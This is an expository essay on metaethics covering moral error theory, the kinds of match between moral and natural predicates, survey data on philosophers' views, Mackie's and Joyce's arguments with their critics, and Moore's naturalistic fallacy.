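# Moral error theory and whether moral terms could be the same as natural ones

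## Five ways in which a moral word and a natural word can match

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what people mean when they call an act wrong, whether such claims are ever true, and what could make them true. The question of which acts are wrong belongs to ethics proper. Moral error theory is the metaethical position that people who make moral claims are trying to describe the world but never succeed, because nothing has the properties those claims ascribe. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie named the theory in 1977. Moral naturalists hold instead that moral words refer to ordinary features of the world that people can investigate by observation, and that many moral claims are therefore true.

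A naturalist who says that "wrong" matches some natural description has to say what kind of match they mean. Two words can apply to the same things by coincidence, stand for the same property, share a meaning, or play the same role in people's lives. An argument that establishes one of these matches may not establish the others, and much of the dispute between error theorists and naturalists is about which one a given argument establishes.

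### Word, concept, property, extension

In the sentence "The soup is hot", the predicate is "is hot", the part that remains when "the soup" is removed. The predicate expresses a concept, which a speaker must grasp to use the words with understanding. It ascribes a property, which the soup has if the sentence is true. It also has an extension, the set of everything to which it truly applies, including this soup and the sun.

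*Properties concepts and empirical identity* uses the example of heat to distinguish concepts from properties. Scientists may well have shown that heat is the same property as molecular kinetic energy, but the concepts differ, since a person who knows no science can have the concept of heat without the concept of molecular kinetic energy. Properties also differ from extensions, since boiling a kettle adds to the extension of "hot" without changing what it is to be hot.

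### The five relations

Two predicates are coextensive when they apply to exactly the same things. The stock example is "has a heart" and "has kidneys". Philosophers suppose that every creature with either organ has the other, although this isn't strictly true, since some dialysis patients have no kidneys. Nobody concludes that having a heart is the same thing as having kidneys. The coextension is accidental because evolution could have produced an animal with a heart and no kidneys. Suppose, similarly, that every wrong act in history has lowered the total of human happiness, and that every act that lowered it has been wrong. "Is wrong" and "lowers total happiness" would then be coextensive so far. That would reveal little about what wrongness is if somebody could still commit a wrong that left people happier on the whole.

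Necessary coextension is stricter, requiring two predicates to apply to the same things in every possible case. Philosophers usually define it using possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), for instance, counts two claims as necessarily equivalent when they are true at the same worlds. The usual example of necessary coextension is "triangular" and "trilateral", since in every possible world a closed, straight-sided figure has three angles if and only if it has three sides.

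Two predicates match by identity of property when they ascribe the same feature, as "is water" and "is H2O" do. Metaphysicians disagree about whether necessarily coextensive predicates always ascribe the same property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* illustrates the dispute with triangles. One side holds that a figure is triangular in virtue of its angles and trilateral in virtue of its sides, so these are two properties. The other side, the intensionalists, holds that being three-angled and being three-sided are the same property because the two always go together. The dispute matters for ethics because several philosophers argue from supervenience (the thesis that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect) that every moral predicate has a necessarily coextensive natural one. If intensionalism is also true, moral properties are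 natural properties. An opponent of naturalism who rejects intensionalism can accept the coextension and still deny that moral properties are natural.

Identity of property guarantees necessary coextension only when both words refer to that property in every possible world. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) is mainly about goodness, so the phrase "the subject of *Principia Ethica*" refers to goodness without any moral vocabulary. But Moore could have written about botany instead, and then the phrase would have referred to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) uses the example to show how easily a non-moral phrase can refer to a moral property. An interesting identity needs two words that meet this condition, as "water" and "H2O" are supposed to.

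Identity of meaning is stricter still. The usual test is whether a competent speaker could sensibly wonder about the link between the two words. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" have the same meaning, and someone who asks "I know he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" does not understand the word. "I know it is water, but is it H2O?" was a sensible question before modern chemistry, and people who could not answer it still knew how to use the word "water". "Water" and "H2O" therefore differ in meaning even though they share a property, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* uses the identity of water with H2O as an example of this.

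These four relations can be ordered from strongest to weakest. Identity of meaning entails identity of property (where the words ascribe a property at all), which entails necessary coextension, which entails coextension in the actual world. If nothing is wrong, then "is wrong" applies to nothing, so it is coextensive with "is a unicorn". If moral properties could not possibly exist, as some error theorists think, then "is wrong" is even necessarily coextensive with "is a round square". Finding a descriptive predicate that is coextensive with a moral one is therefore not enough to establish naturalism.

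Sameness of functional role is separate from the ladder, and the phrase "functionally identical" can mislead because philosophers use it in two senses. In one sense, two terms have the same role when they occupy the same place in a network of principles. Frank Jackson's theory of ethics uses roles of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* summarizes it, ethical terms pick out the properties that play a certain role in the conceptual network determined by "mature folk morality" (roughly, ordinary moral opinion after enough criticism). In the other sense, two terms have the same role when they do the same job in thought and practice. People use a word like "wrong" to settle what to do, to blame and to punish, and a word in another language has the same role if its speakers use it for those purposes.

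The words "kosher" and "halal", applied to food, show that two words can have the same practical role but different places in a network of terms. Each guides what an observant person eats, but they belong to different dietary codes and have different extensions: wine can be kosher but is not halal, while most Muslim jurists permit camel meat, which is never kosher. The reverse is also possible. When an anthropologist who has memorised the whole Jewish code but eats whatever she likes uses the word "kosher", it has the same links to the code's other terms as it does for a believer, but it doesn't guide what she eats. Similarly, "wrong" and "lowers total happiness" might be coextensive, even necessarily, while people use only "wrong" to condemn.

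### Natural and descriptive

Writers on this subject often use "natural" and "descriptive" interchangeably, though strictly "natural" applies to properties and "descriptive" to words. A natural property is usually defined as one we can learn about through scientific methods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-naturalism lists eight competing definitions, including that natural properties confer causal powers and that people can know them only through experience. Some of the eight are easy to reject. For example, if natural properties were just those that the natural sciences study, a property that no scientist ever investigated could not be natural.

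Descriptive words include "pink", "shiny" and "bigger than a bread box", while normative words include "good", "wrong" and "reason". Words like "cruel" and "brave" are hard to classify because they seem to both describe and evaluate. Jackson proposes counting every doubtful case as normative.

Natural properties and descriptive words do not always match. "Is commanded by God" is descriptive, but the property it ascribes would be supernatural, so McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, count supernatural properties among the descriptive ones. A property could also be natural and have no descriptive name. Jonathan Dancy uses the label "one-term naturalism" for the view that goodness is a natural property and that only a moral word refers to it. Asked which natural property goodness is, a naturalist of this kind can coherently answer that it is goodness. A naturalist therefore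 need not believe that moral words have natural equivalents. The encyclopedia's verdict on attempts to define the natural is that "it's all a bit of a muddle". Arguments about whether words match depend on vocabulary, and for them a natural or descriptive predicate is one that describes how things are without moral or other normative words.

### What each position says about "wrong"

Non-cognitivists deny that a person who says "Stealing is wrong" is asserting anything. On A. J. Ayer's 1936 version, it is as if the speaker had said "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval, without the word "wrong". A word that ascribes no property cannot share one with a natural word, so the only one of the five relations left to the non-cognitivist is sameness of practical role. This also makes it risky for a naturalist to define moral words by their role. Expressivists, the main heirs of the non-cognitivists,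 hold that the meaning of a normative word consists in expressing states of mind that regulate action, so a purely practical definition grants much of their view.

Error theorists are cognitivists, which means they take moral judgements to be beliefs and "Stealing is wrong" to be an assertion that aims at truth. But they hold that no claim ascribing a moral property is true. They think "wrong" is like "unicorn", which applies to nothing, rather than "reptile", which is false of a dog but true of other animals. They can accept "Stealing is not wrong" as true in the way that "My dog is not a unicorn" is true, without meaning that stealing is permissible. Some extend the theory beyond morality. Bart Streumer, according to the overview of the topic on PhilPapers, an online philosophy index, is an error theorist about everything irreducibly normative.

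Error theorists and non-cognitivists are easy to confuse because both deny that moral claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) distinguishes three theses: that moral beliefs are not the kind of thing that could be true or false, that they could be true or false but are neither, and that they are all false. Non-cognitivists traditionally hold that moral judgements cannot be true or false, although recent versions of the view often allow a minimal sort of moral truth. Mackie held that moral claims are false. Richard Joyce's error theory holds that they are neither true nor false, so careful definitions of error theory use "untrue" to cover both positions.

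Everyone else in the debate is a success theorist, someone who thinks that some claims ascribing moral properties are true. Analytic naturalists think that moral claims mean the same as certain natural claims, usually very complicated ones. If they are right, a person could in principle discover the basic principles of morality by reflecting on what moral words mean. Non-analytic naturalists, also called synthetic naturalists, deny that the claims are synonymous. Those who think that a descriptive word also refers to goodness take as their model "water" and "H2O", which refer to the same substance but differ in meaning. In 1988, for example, Richard Boyd identified moral goodness with a cluster of properties that help to satisfy human needs and tend to occur together, and his view does not require "good" to mean this.

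Non-naturalists believe that moral properties exist but deny that they are identical with or reducible to natural ones. Moore's view of goodness is the standard example. A non-naturalist can accept that "good" and "pleasant" are necessarily coextensive, but must deny that goodness is pleasantness. So a naturalist and a non-naturalist could agree about which acts are wrong in every possible world and still disagree about what wrongness is.

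Other views hold that moral facts exist but depend on minds. A diamond's price depends on what people think, although its being made of carbon does not. Perhaps wrongness is more like the price, and an act might be wrong because a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. The reference works disagree about whether such a view is naturalist. *Moral Anti-Realism* counts it as naturalist if science can accommodate the attitudes involved, while *Moral Naturalism* restricts the name to facts that do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes. The narrower usage matters when one reads surveys. "Wrong" and "would draw disapproval from a fully informed and impartial observer" are one more pair of predicates that could stand in any of the five relations.

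This classification is incomplete. *Ethical Naturalism, Non-Naturalism, and In-Between* treats two of the dominant options, reductive naturalism and a non-naturalism on which moral properties are primitive, as extremes. It places many neglected positions between them, including most ancient and medieval views.

Naturalism about moral facts is also different from naturalism about the world, the thesis that everything that exists is natural. Error theorists are not moral naturalists, since they believe in no moral facts, but most of them are naturalists about the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism suggests that this is quite likely what leads them to error theory. They suspect that moral properties, if there were any, would have features that no natural property could have. The simplest argument for moral naturalism is that everything is natural and there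 are moral facts, so moral facts are natural. These error theorists accept the first premise but reject the second.

### How many philosophers hold each view

The survey PhilPapers lists as its most recent took place in October and November 2020. Organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly at English-speaking universities or with publications in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. One question, quoted here from PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, offered a choice between "non-naturalism, constructivism, expressivism, naturalist realism, or error theory". Roughly a thousand people answered it.

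| View | Accept or lean toward it | Chose it and no other |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Other | 11.6% | not given |

Constructivism is the survey's nearest label for views on which moral facts depend on minds. The middle column adds up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several views. Naturalist realism has the most supporters, but well short of a majority. Error theory has the fewest among the named options, with 54.

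On two broader questions that went to all respondents, 62.1% favoured moral realism and 26.1% anti-realism, while 69.3% favoured cognitivism and 20.7% non-cognitivism. The share for non-cognitivism is about twice the share for expressivism on the five-way question, probably in part because a choice between two labels sorts people differently from a choice among five. The five-way question was also one of sixty that the organisers assigned at random to a sixth of respondents and left optional for the rest, so most of its answers came from people who volunteered for extra questions. It also did not divide naturalists by the kind of match they believe in, so someone who thinks that "wrong" is synonymous with a natural description and someone who thinks that no other word refers to wrongness would both have ticked "naturalist realism".

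## Moral error theory: what it claims and how it is argued

Many true sentences contain moral words, so moral error theory can't quite be the view that all moral judgements are false, though people often summarise it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral anti-realism gives the example "Augustine believed that stealing pears was wrong", which no error theorist objects to. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, makes the same point about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning objects released. Some of them thought it was lighter than air, so a chemist could truly say that if an object burned and its phlogiston escaped, the object would get slightly heavier.

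Error theorists count as untrue only claims that ascribe a moral property, such as wrongness or virtue, to an actual act, person or state of affairs. Some very short sentences still pose problems for this narrower version.

### If stealing is not wrong, is it permissible?

An error theorist denies that stealing is wrong. It seems to follow that stealing is not wrong, which seems close to saying that stealing is permissible. But "Stealing is permissible" sounds like a moral claim, and the same claim about torture sounds outrageous.

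Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, seems to commit error theorists to the conclusion that stealing is permissible. It includes what Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, call the dual schema, which says that an act is permissible if and only if refraining from it is not required, and required if and only if refraining from it is not permissible. To call stealing wrong is to say that refraining from it is required. Error theorists say that nothing is required, so refraining from stealing isn't required, and by the schema stealing is permissible. If they then deny that stealing is permissible, because permissibility is a moral property too, the schema implies that refraining from stealing is required, and so that stealing is wrong. Ronald Dworkin and Christine Tiefensee both take this as a reason to reject error theory.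 Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and justifying reasons in the formal objection to moral error theory*, traces the problem to error theorists' denial of a set of properties that philosophers define by contrast with one another.

Tiefensee's version of the objection concerns meaning. On the standard theory of words like "ought" and "may", which the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed, a speaker who uses them ranks possible worlds from better to worse. An act is required if people do it in all the top-ranked worlds and permissible if they do it in at least one. *Formulating moral error theory*, a reply to Tiefensee, presents the objection in simplified form as a dilemma. If the moral ranking ranks all worlds equally, every world is top-ranked and everything is permissible. If it ranks some worlds below others, whatever happens only in the lower worlds is wrong. An error theorist cannot accept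 either result.

One reply is that "not wrong" implies "permissible" only conversationally. "I ate some of the biscuits" suggests that I left a few, but I can add "in fact I ate them all" without contradicting myself. The encyclopedia treats "Stealing is not wrong" similarly. In everyday talk nobody has error theory in mind, so saying that an act is not wrong implies that it is at least permissible. In a discussion of metaethics the implication disappears, and the error theorist can say that torture is neither wrong nor permissible. This explains why the theory sounds worse than it is. But it doesn't answer Dworkin and Tiefensee, who hold that permissibility follows logically from "not wrong", because adding a remark can't cancel a logical consequence.

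The error theorist can reply that "permissible" has two senses. If there is no God, then God does not forbid stealing, but it would be odd to conclude that God permits it, because permission is a status that somebody has to confer. Similarly, if "morally permissible" means only "not morally wrong", the error theorist can agree that stealing is permissible, as is everything else. Calling stealing permissible in this sense neither ascribes a moral property to it nor recommends it. If "permissible" instead ascribes a positive moral status, the error theorist can deny that anything is permissible, but must then reject the dual schema.

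Streumer and Wodak (2023) reject the schema in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*, arguing that it is much more contentious than philosophers usually assume and that it also creates tension with views other than error theory. *On the Alleged Error of Formal Objections to Normative Error Theory* contends that the formal objection may survive their arguments. Even if it does, the thin reading of "permissible" is still available, and on that reading the objection only prevents the error theorist from denying a harmless sentence.

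The remaining option is to say that "Stealing is wrong" is neither true nor false. P. F. Strawson held this about "The present king of France is wise", since France has no king for the sentence to be true or false of. On his view, "The present king of France is not wise" also lacks a truth value, because it too presupposes a king. If moral claims presuppose something that does not exist, then "Stealing is wrong", "Stealing is not wrong" and "Stealing is permissible" may all lack a truth value, and the argument for permissibility has no true premise to start from. Wouter Kalf, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, argues that an error theorist can make a presupposition of this kind work. The theory is then somewhat awkward to state, because its defenders have to say "It is not true that stealing is wrong" instead of the simpler "Stealing is not wrong".

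Joyce adds that "Stealing is wrong" can be rephrased as "Wrongness is had by stealing", which makes wrongness the subject, like the king of France. Whether that subject refers to anything depends on whether wrongness merely has no instances or could not have any. Phlogiston doesn't exist but might have, so there is arguably a property of being phlogiston that nothing has. If wrongness is impossible, like a round square, there may be no such property, and claims about it would be neither true nor false.

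### The conceptual claim and the ontological claim

People can use a word every day, agree on what it applies to, and still never say anything true with it. Joyce's example is the Polynesian concept of *tapu*, from which English gets "taboo". A tapu object carries a kind of pollution, which can pass to a person by contact and which people remove by ritual, usually washing. The islanders agreed about which things were tapu. A European visitor who did not believe in the pollution could not translate "tapu" as "morally forbidden" and conclude that the islanders had unusual moral opinions, because the pollution was central to what they meant. He had to conclude that nothing was tapu. Similarly, European chemists could agree that phlogiston was escaping from any flame, even though phlogiston does not exist.

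Arguments for an error theory therefore have two steps. The first is a conceptual claim about what a discourse commits its users to. In Joyce's deliberately simple schema, this is the claim that a thing is F if and only if it is P, Q and R. The second is the ontological claim that nothing is P, Q and R. It follows that nothing is F.

The argument depends on which commitments go into the schema, because people often find out that they were wrong about something without concluding that it doesn't exist. Joyce counts a commitment as non-negotiable if we would refuse to translate a foreign word by ours on learning that its speakers lacked that commitment. Suppose a people used the word "schmogiston" to explain burning but denied that schmogiston was stored in objects or released by fire. We would probably decide that they were not talking about phlogiston. The non-negotiable part need not be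 a single belief. A translation might survive disagreement about any one of three propositions but not about all of them. Joyce admits that the test is hard to apply, because we have to judge what we would say about a translation nobody has had to make.

Kalf raises a different difficulty, about how a moral claim is linked to its commitment. Error theorists usually say that "Stealing is wrong" conceptually entails that a special kind of reason exists, so that anyone who fully understood the claim would see the connection. He thinks this is highly problematic and recommends metaphysical entailment instead. "There is water in the glass" metaphysically entails that there is hydrogen in the glass, although a competent speaker may never have heard of hydrogen. An error theorist who accepted this proposal would not need to show that ordinary speakers have any theory of reasons in mind. The conceptual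 claim would then be partly about what wrongness would have to be, and only partly about the word "wrong".

Some philosophers accept the ontological claim but reject the conceptual one, as *The error in the error theory* (2008) does. However, much of the classic case for error theory concerns the ontological claim.

### Mackie on relativity and queerness

J. L. Mackie gave two main arguments in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). The argument from relativity starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies and periods. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) presents it as an inference to the best explanation. Disagreement alone proves little, since scientists also disagree about matters of fact. But scientific disagreements usually come from thin evidence or speculative hypotheses, while moral disagreements seem to come from differences in how people live.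 In Mackie's example, people approve of monogamy because they grew up in a society that practises it, rather than adopting it because they discovered it was right.

The obvious reply is that people everywhere share a few basic principles and apply them to different circumstances. A society with many more women than men might permit polygamy to promote the general welfare, while another forbids it for the same reason. Mackie answered that people rarely reason from such principles but react strongly to particular acts, and that these reactions vary. His answer has some force, but the argument from moral disagreement is a weaker case for error theory than it seems. If moral codes reflect ways of life, moral facts may also vary with ways of life, in which case many moral claims are true. The argument is evidence against a single set of objective values, and error theory follows only if moral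 claims are about such values.

Mackie put more weight on the argument from queerness ("queer" here means strange). He wrote that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" (quoted on the revision site Philosophy A Level). He gave several reasons for thinking so, some stronger than others.

According to the metaphysical strand, if it is an objective fact that I must not steal, then the world contains a requirement on my conduct that nobody issued. Mackie sometimes put this in terms of reasons: an objective prescription would give a person a reason to act that was, in words the encyclopedia quotes, "independent of that agent's desires or purposes". He also asked how such a fact could be connected to the ordinary facts beneath it. People say an act is wrong *because* it is deliberately cruel, but an act's being cruel, in the purely descriptive sense, does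 not logically entail that it is wrong, and Mackie could not see what in the world the "because" referred to. Harvard University (2018) lecture notes on the chapter present this as a separate argument, from supervenience.

The motivational strand is modelled on Plato's Form of the Good, which moves anybody who knows it to pursue it. On this model, an objective value would have what Mackie called "to-be-pursuedness" built in, so that merely perceiving it would produce a motive, whatever the perceiver had wanted before. Such a property would certainly be strange, but it is much less clear that morality requires one. A deeply depressed person may see quite well that he ought to visit his mother and feel no pull to do it, and many philosophers think that moral judgement usually, but not always, motivates people. If they are right, the motivational strand refutes a view that ordinary moral claims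 don't depend on.

In the epistemological strand, Mackie argued that if values are unlike everything else, we could be aware of them only through a special faculty of moral perception or intuition, unlike our ordinary ways of knowing. This strand has no independent force against naturalists, who hold that people can observe or infer goodness in the usual ways. It has some against non-naturalists, although Mackie conceded that knowledge of number and necessity poses a similar problem. He answered that empiricists should explain that knowledge too, and he hoped that they could.

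That leaves the claim about demands and reasons as the part of the argument that later error theorists develop.

### Did Mackie believe the theory he named?

Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that almost everyone has misread the chapter in which these arguments appear. On the usual reading, Mackie holds that moral values would have to be objective to exist, and so that there are none. On Berker's reading, Mackie thinks moral values exist but depend on human desires, decisions and concerns. The error in "error theory" is then the assumption, built into ordinary moral thought, that these values are objective.

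Mackie's wording is part of the evidence that he was a subjectivist. By Berker's count, he says 46 times in the chapter that there are no objective values and 14 times that there are no objective moral values, but he never says that there are no moral values. When he describes his error theory and writes that "these claims are all false", he is referring to people's implicit claims to be "pointing to something objectively prescriptive", not to their moral judgements. Mackie also spends the second half of the book working out what a good morality would contain. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving God's non-existence and then asking whether He was wise and loving. But if Mackie was a subjectivist, the second half is consistent with his denial of objective values, because he was asking which rules we would do best to adopt. In a book he finished just before his death in 1981, he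 called his view "an adequate reply to nihilism about value".

The case for Berker's reading is not conclusive. Mackie also called himself a moral sceptic, which Berker finds somewhat puzzling, and at one point Mackie says that one way of stating his thesis is that value statements cannot be true or false, before warning that this formulation is misleading. Berker admits that the passage makes his reading somewhat less plausible. It is also unclear how a judgement can be true if a false assumption is built into it. "Atom" once meant something that nobody could divide, but when physicists divided atoms, they concluded that atoms had parts, not that there were no atoms. Mackie may have thought that "good" could likewise remain in use after the assumption of objectivity was given up. Ridge, in *Reinventing Ethics*, proposes another non-standard reading, which draws on Mackie's long discussion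 of how the meanings of "good" and "ought" shift with context.

If Berker is right, the arguments from relativity and queerness were never meant to show that stealing isn't wrong. They lead to that conclusion only if we add the premise that a value which depends on us is not a moral value, and modern error theorists must defend this premise.

### Joyce's gladiator and Olson's favouring relation

Joyce defends such a premise by appealing to reasons for action. He describes Celadus, whom the Romans have forced to become a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, and they apply to Celadus although he never agreed to them and hates the institution. In that sense he ought not to throw sand. But suppose that throwing sand would save his life and that nobody would punish him for it. Then he has no reason to obey the rule and an excellent reason to break it.

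Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that etiquette is similar. The rule against talking with one's mouth full still applies to a diner who says he doesn't care about manners. He is being rude, but he may have no reason to stop. Rules of this kind are categorical in a weak sense, because they apply to people regardless of what they want, but they do not by themselves give anyone a reason to act.

Joyce thinks people take morality to be different. We treat the diner and the gladiator as people who break a rule they have no reason to follow. But when a murderer says he doesn't care about morality, we still think he had a reason not to kill. This is a categorical reason, one that a person has whatever he wants and whatever institutions he has joined. The argument runs as follows.

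1. If a person morally ought to do something, he ought to do it whether or not he cares to and whether or not it serves his interests.
2. If a person morally ought to do something, he has a reason to do it.
3. So if a person morally ought to do something, he can have a reason to do it whether or not he cares to and whether or not it serves his interests.
4. There are no such reasons.
5. So nobody is ever under a moral obligation.

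*On the Validity of A Simple Argument for Moral Error Theory* contends that this argument is invalid as it stands. One gap is that its premises cover different situations. The opening premise says that the obligation would remain if the person's desires were different. The premise about reasons, read as a plain conditional, covers only his actual situation, where he might have a reason because he happens to fear prison. To reach the conclusion about reasons, Joyce needs an obligation to bring a reason with it in every possible situation. This claim is stronger, but it is probably the one he has in mind, since he takes it to be part of the concept of obligation.

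The denial that there are categorical reasons needs the most argument. Joyce bases it on an account of reasons rather than on a feeling that categorical reasons would be strange. Very roughly, he argues that a person has a reason to do what he would want himself to do if he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned perfectly. Because people begin with different desires, and perfect reasoning would not bring them all to the same ones, their reasons differ too. A thoroughly heartless man might not want to be kind even if he were fully informed and reasoned perfectly, so he might have no reason to be kind.

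Jonas Olson's 2014 version drops this theory of rationality. According to Sampson's *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, Olson claims that moral facts entail that some facts favour certain courses of action, and that this favouring is irreducibly normative. If I want tea, the fact that the kettle has boiled favours getting up. That relation is reducible, because we can restate it as the fact that getting up will help me get what I want. The fact that a child is drowning is supposed to favour jumping in even for someone who wants nothing that jumping in would achieve, and we cannot restate this relation in terms of aims or rules. Olson holds that such relations are queer, by which he means ontologically suspicious, and that we should not believe in them. He calls the judgement that they are suspicious "metaphysical bedrock" and says that no further argument for it is possible.

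Each version has a weakness. Joyce's opponents can attack his argument by denying that reasons depend on desires. Olson needs no theory of reasons, but he has nothing to offer a reader who considers the drowning child and finds nothing queer in the thought that there is a reason to help.

### Joyce's second case

Joyce came to share some of this dissatisfaction. In *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024), he criticises both Mackie and his own earlier book for relying too heavily on one or two master arguments, and offers a collection of arguments instead. In *Morality*, a review of the book, Morris (2025) describes a case by elimination, in which Joyce argues in turn against non-cognitivism, non-naturalist and mind-dependent accounts of moral facts, naturalism, and accounts of morality that do without moral responsibility. Joyce concludes that error theory is probably true.

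Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds three independent arguments for moral error theory in Joyce's book and thinks that none of them succeeds. One, the argument from naturalism, is that there are no moral facts because they have no place in a natural world. Jaquet objects that Joyce assumes that the world contains only physical facts, and gives several reasons to reject this assumption. Another, the argument from unreliability, is that moral intuitions are untrustworthy and so cannot justify moral beliefs. Jaquet disputes Joyce's grounds for distrusting them. Even if moral intuitions are untrustworthy, the argument gives us a reason to stop believing in moral facts rather than a proof that there are none, because unjustified beliefs can be true.

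Unlike any of Mackie's arguments, the argument from responsibility locates the error in how we see ourselves. In the encyclopedia's version, a person morally ought to do something only if he is a moral agent, somebody who can deserve praise or blame. To deserve either, he must have a certain kind of control over what he does. No such control exists in nature, because our choices are the products of causes we did not choose. So nobody is a moral agent, and nobody morally ought to do anything.

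Jaquet questions both halves of this argument. Some form of responsibility may well exist, since many philosophers think that a person is responsible for an act if he did it for his own reasons and without compulsion, whatever caused him to have those reasons. And some moral facts don't seem to involve responsibility at all. If an earthquake buries a child, that is terrible even though nobody is to blame. An argument about responsibility might therefore rule out obligation but not goodness and badness, which is less than error theorists claim. Joyce would then need one of his other arguments to show that nothing is good or bad, and having several arguments would protect his theory less than it seems to.

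Moberger and Olson (2025) are sympathetic to error theory, at least in Olson's case. In *How to Argue for the Error Theory*, they doubt that Joyce has moved as far from Mackie as he says. They argue that his critique of naturalism closely resembles Mackie's, and they find his critique of non-naturalism less persuasive than Mackie's. The resemblance would be understandable, because naturalists identify wrongness with some natural property. To show that no natural property will do, an error theorist has to name something that wrongness needs and natural properties lack, and the usual candidate is authority over people who don't care.

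Another paper in the same symposium, *Richard Joyce's Argument by Elimination for Moral Error Theory* (2025), attacks the step against non-cognitivism. Joyce observes that ordinary speakers think a person who calls stealing wrong is insincere unless he believes it, and infers that moral talk is about robust moral facts. The paper replies that speakers may expect belief only in a minimal sense, one in which even an expressivist can say that people have moral beliefs. Joyce (2025) answers his four sets of commentators in the same issue, in *Replies to Critics*. Even with Joyce's new argument, error theorists still have to defend the old claim about categorical reasons.

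### Are categorical reasons so strange?

Non-naturalists often accept that moral claims imply categorical reasons but deny that there is anything wrong with such reasons. Being unlike everything else doesn't prove that something doesn't exist. Numbers are very unlike tables, and pain is very unlike mass. Reasons for belief are a closer comparison. If I clearly remember eating toast this morning, I have a reason to believe that I ate toast, whether or not I care what I ate. Anyone who accepts that reason needs a further ground for rejecting a categorical reason not to steal. An error theorist can try to explain reasons for belief in some other way, or can extend the theory to all irreducibly normative reasons, as Olson and Bart Streumer do, in which case morality is no longer uniquely strange.

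Joyce appeals to a theory of reasons to avoid a stalemate of intuitions, but this only postpones the stalemate. We judge any theory of reasons partly by what it implies about particular people, and the view that reasons depend on desires implies that a contented torturer with no sympathy may have no reason to stop. Joyce accepts this implication, but a philosopher who is sure that the torturer has a reason to stop will think it refutes the view.

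Sampson generalises this reply. He takes his method from G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. His favourite comparison is with Zeno's argument that nothing moves, because anything that moved would have to complete an infinite number of tasks, which is impossible. Most people cannot say which premise is mistaken, but they reasonably still believe in motion, because it is far more credible that cars move than that Zeno's abstract premises are both true. Sampson thinks that we should treat error theory the same way. His example is that burning someone alive for the reading light is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is something to be said against it even if other considerations could outweigh it. If that is true, there is at least one moral truth, and error theory is false. To accept Olson's argument instead, one would have to find it more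 credible that moral claims involve an irreducibly normative relation of favouring, and that no such relation exists, than that the burning is wrong.

The claim that burning people for light is wrong and the conjunction of Olson's premises cannot both be true, so a consistent person's degrees of confidence in them cannot add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 80% confident in each of two independent premises is 64% confident in their conjunction, and can be at most 36% confident that the burning is wrong. Someone who is 99% confident that it is wrong can be at most 1% confident in the conjunction. Logic alone doesn't determine which confidence to revise. Sampson argues that almost everyone accepts the moral claim, while philosophers split about evenly, at best, on each of the error theorist's premises, and that such widespread disagreement among competent judges should lower anyone's confidence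 in those premises.

He insists that the argument is about how much confidence a claim deserves, not how much people feel. This matters because Joyce's islanders could have reasoned the same way. They were surely more certain that touching a particular corpse was tapu than of anything a foreign visitor told them about metaphysics, and everyone they knew agreed. They were wrong, and their certainty was worthless because its causes had nothing to do with any real pollution. Error theorists say the same of moral certainty, usually with an evolutionary explanation. Sampson replies that such explanations are at least as controversial as the arguments they are supposed to protect, and that Olson's explanation, which is about the social need to enforce cooperation, does not easily extend to the claim about remembering toast.

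So the Moorean reply is strong, but how strong depends on whether moral confidence has a better source than the islanders' confidence had. The reply also doesn't show where the error theorist went wrong. Someone who is certain that burning people for light is wrong can conclude either that categorical reasons exist, as a non-naturalist would, or that burning people can be wrong without such reasons, as many naturalists would.

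## The naturalistic fallacy and the open question argument

A naturalist who is sure that burning people for light is wrong will usually want to say which natural property wrongness is. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that nobody could do this for goodness, which he took to be the basic moral notion. He accused those who tried of committing the "naturalistic fallacy" and defended the accusation with what philosophers now call the open question argument.

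### What Moore accused naturalists of

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore says that a definition, in the sense that matters to him, lists the parts that make up a whole. We can define a horse this way, but not yellow, because yellow is simple. Physicists can tell us which light-vibrations make a normal eye see yellow, but Moore insists that these vibrations are only what corresponds to yellow in space, not what we mean by the word. He thinks goodness is simple in the same way.

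Moore thought it was the business of ethics to discover which properties, besides goodness, all good things have. But if everything good turned out to be pleasant, he thought it would be a mistake to conclude that being good just is being pleasant. Prior's *The Naturalistic Fallacy* describes the fallacy as inferring that a quality is identical to goodness because it always accompanies goodness.

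The name "naturalistic fallacy" is misleading. Moore found the fallacy in the hedonist Jeremy Bentham and the evolutionary ethicist Herbert Spencer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that he also found it in T. H. Green, whose ethics rested on metaphysics rather than science. Later writers also use the phrase for the attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists this separately from the attempts to define moral concepts and to identify moral properties with natural ones. Even if no "ought" follows logically from an "is", goodness might still be a natural property, just as water is H2O even though "There is water in the glass" doesn't logically entail "There is H2O in the glass".

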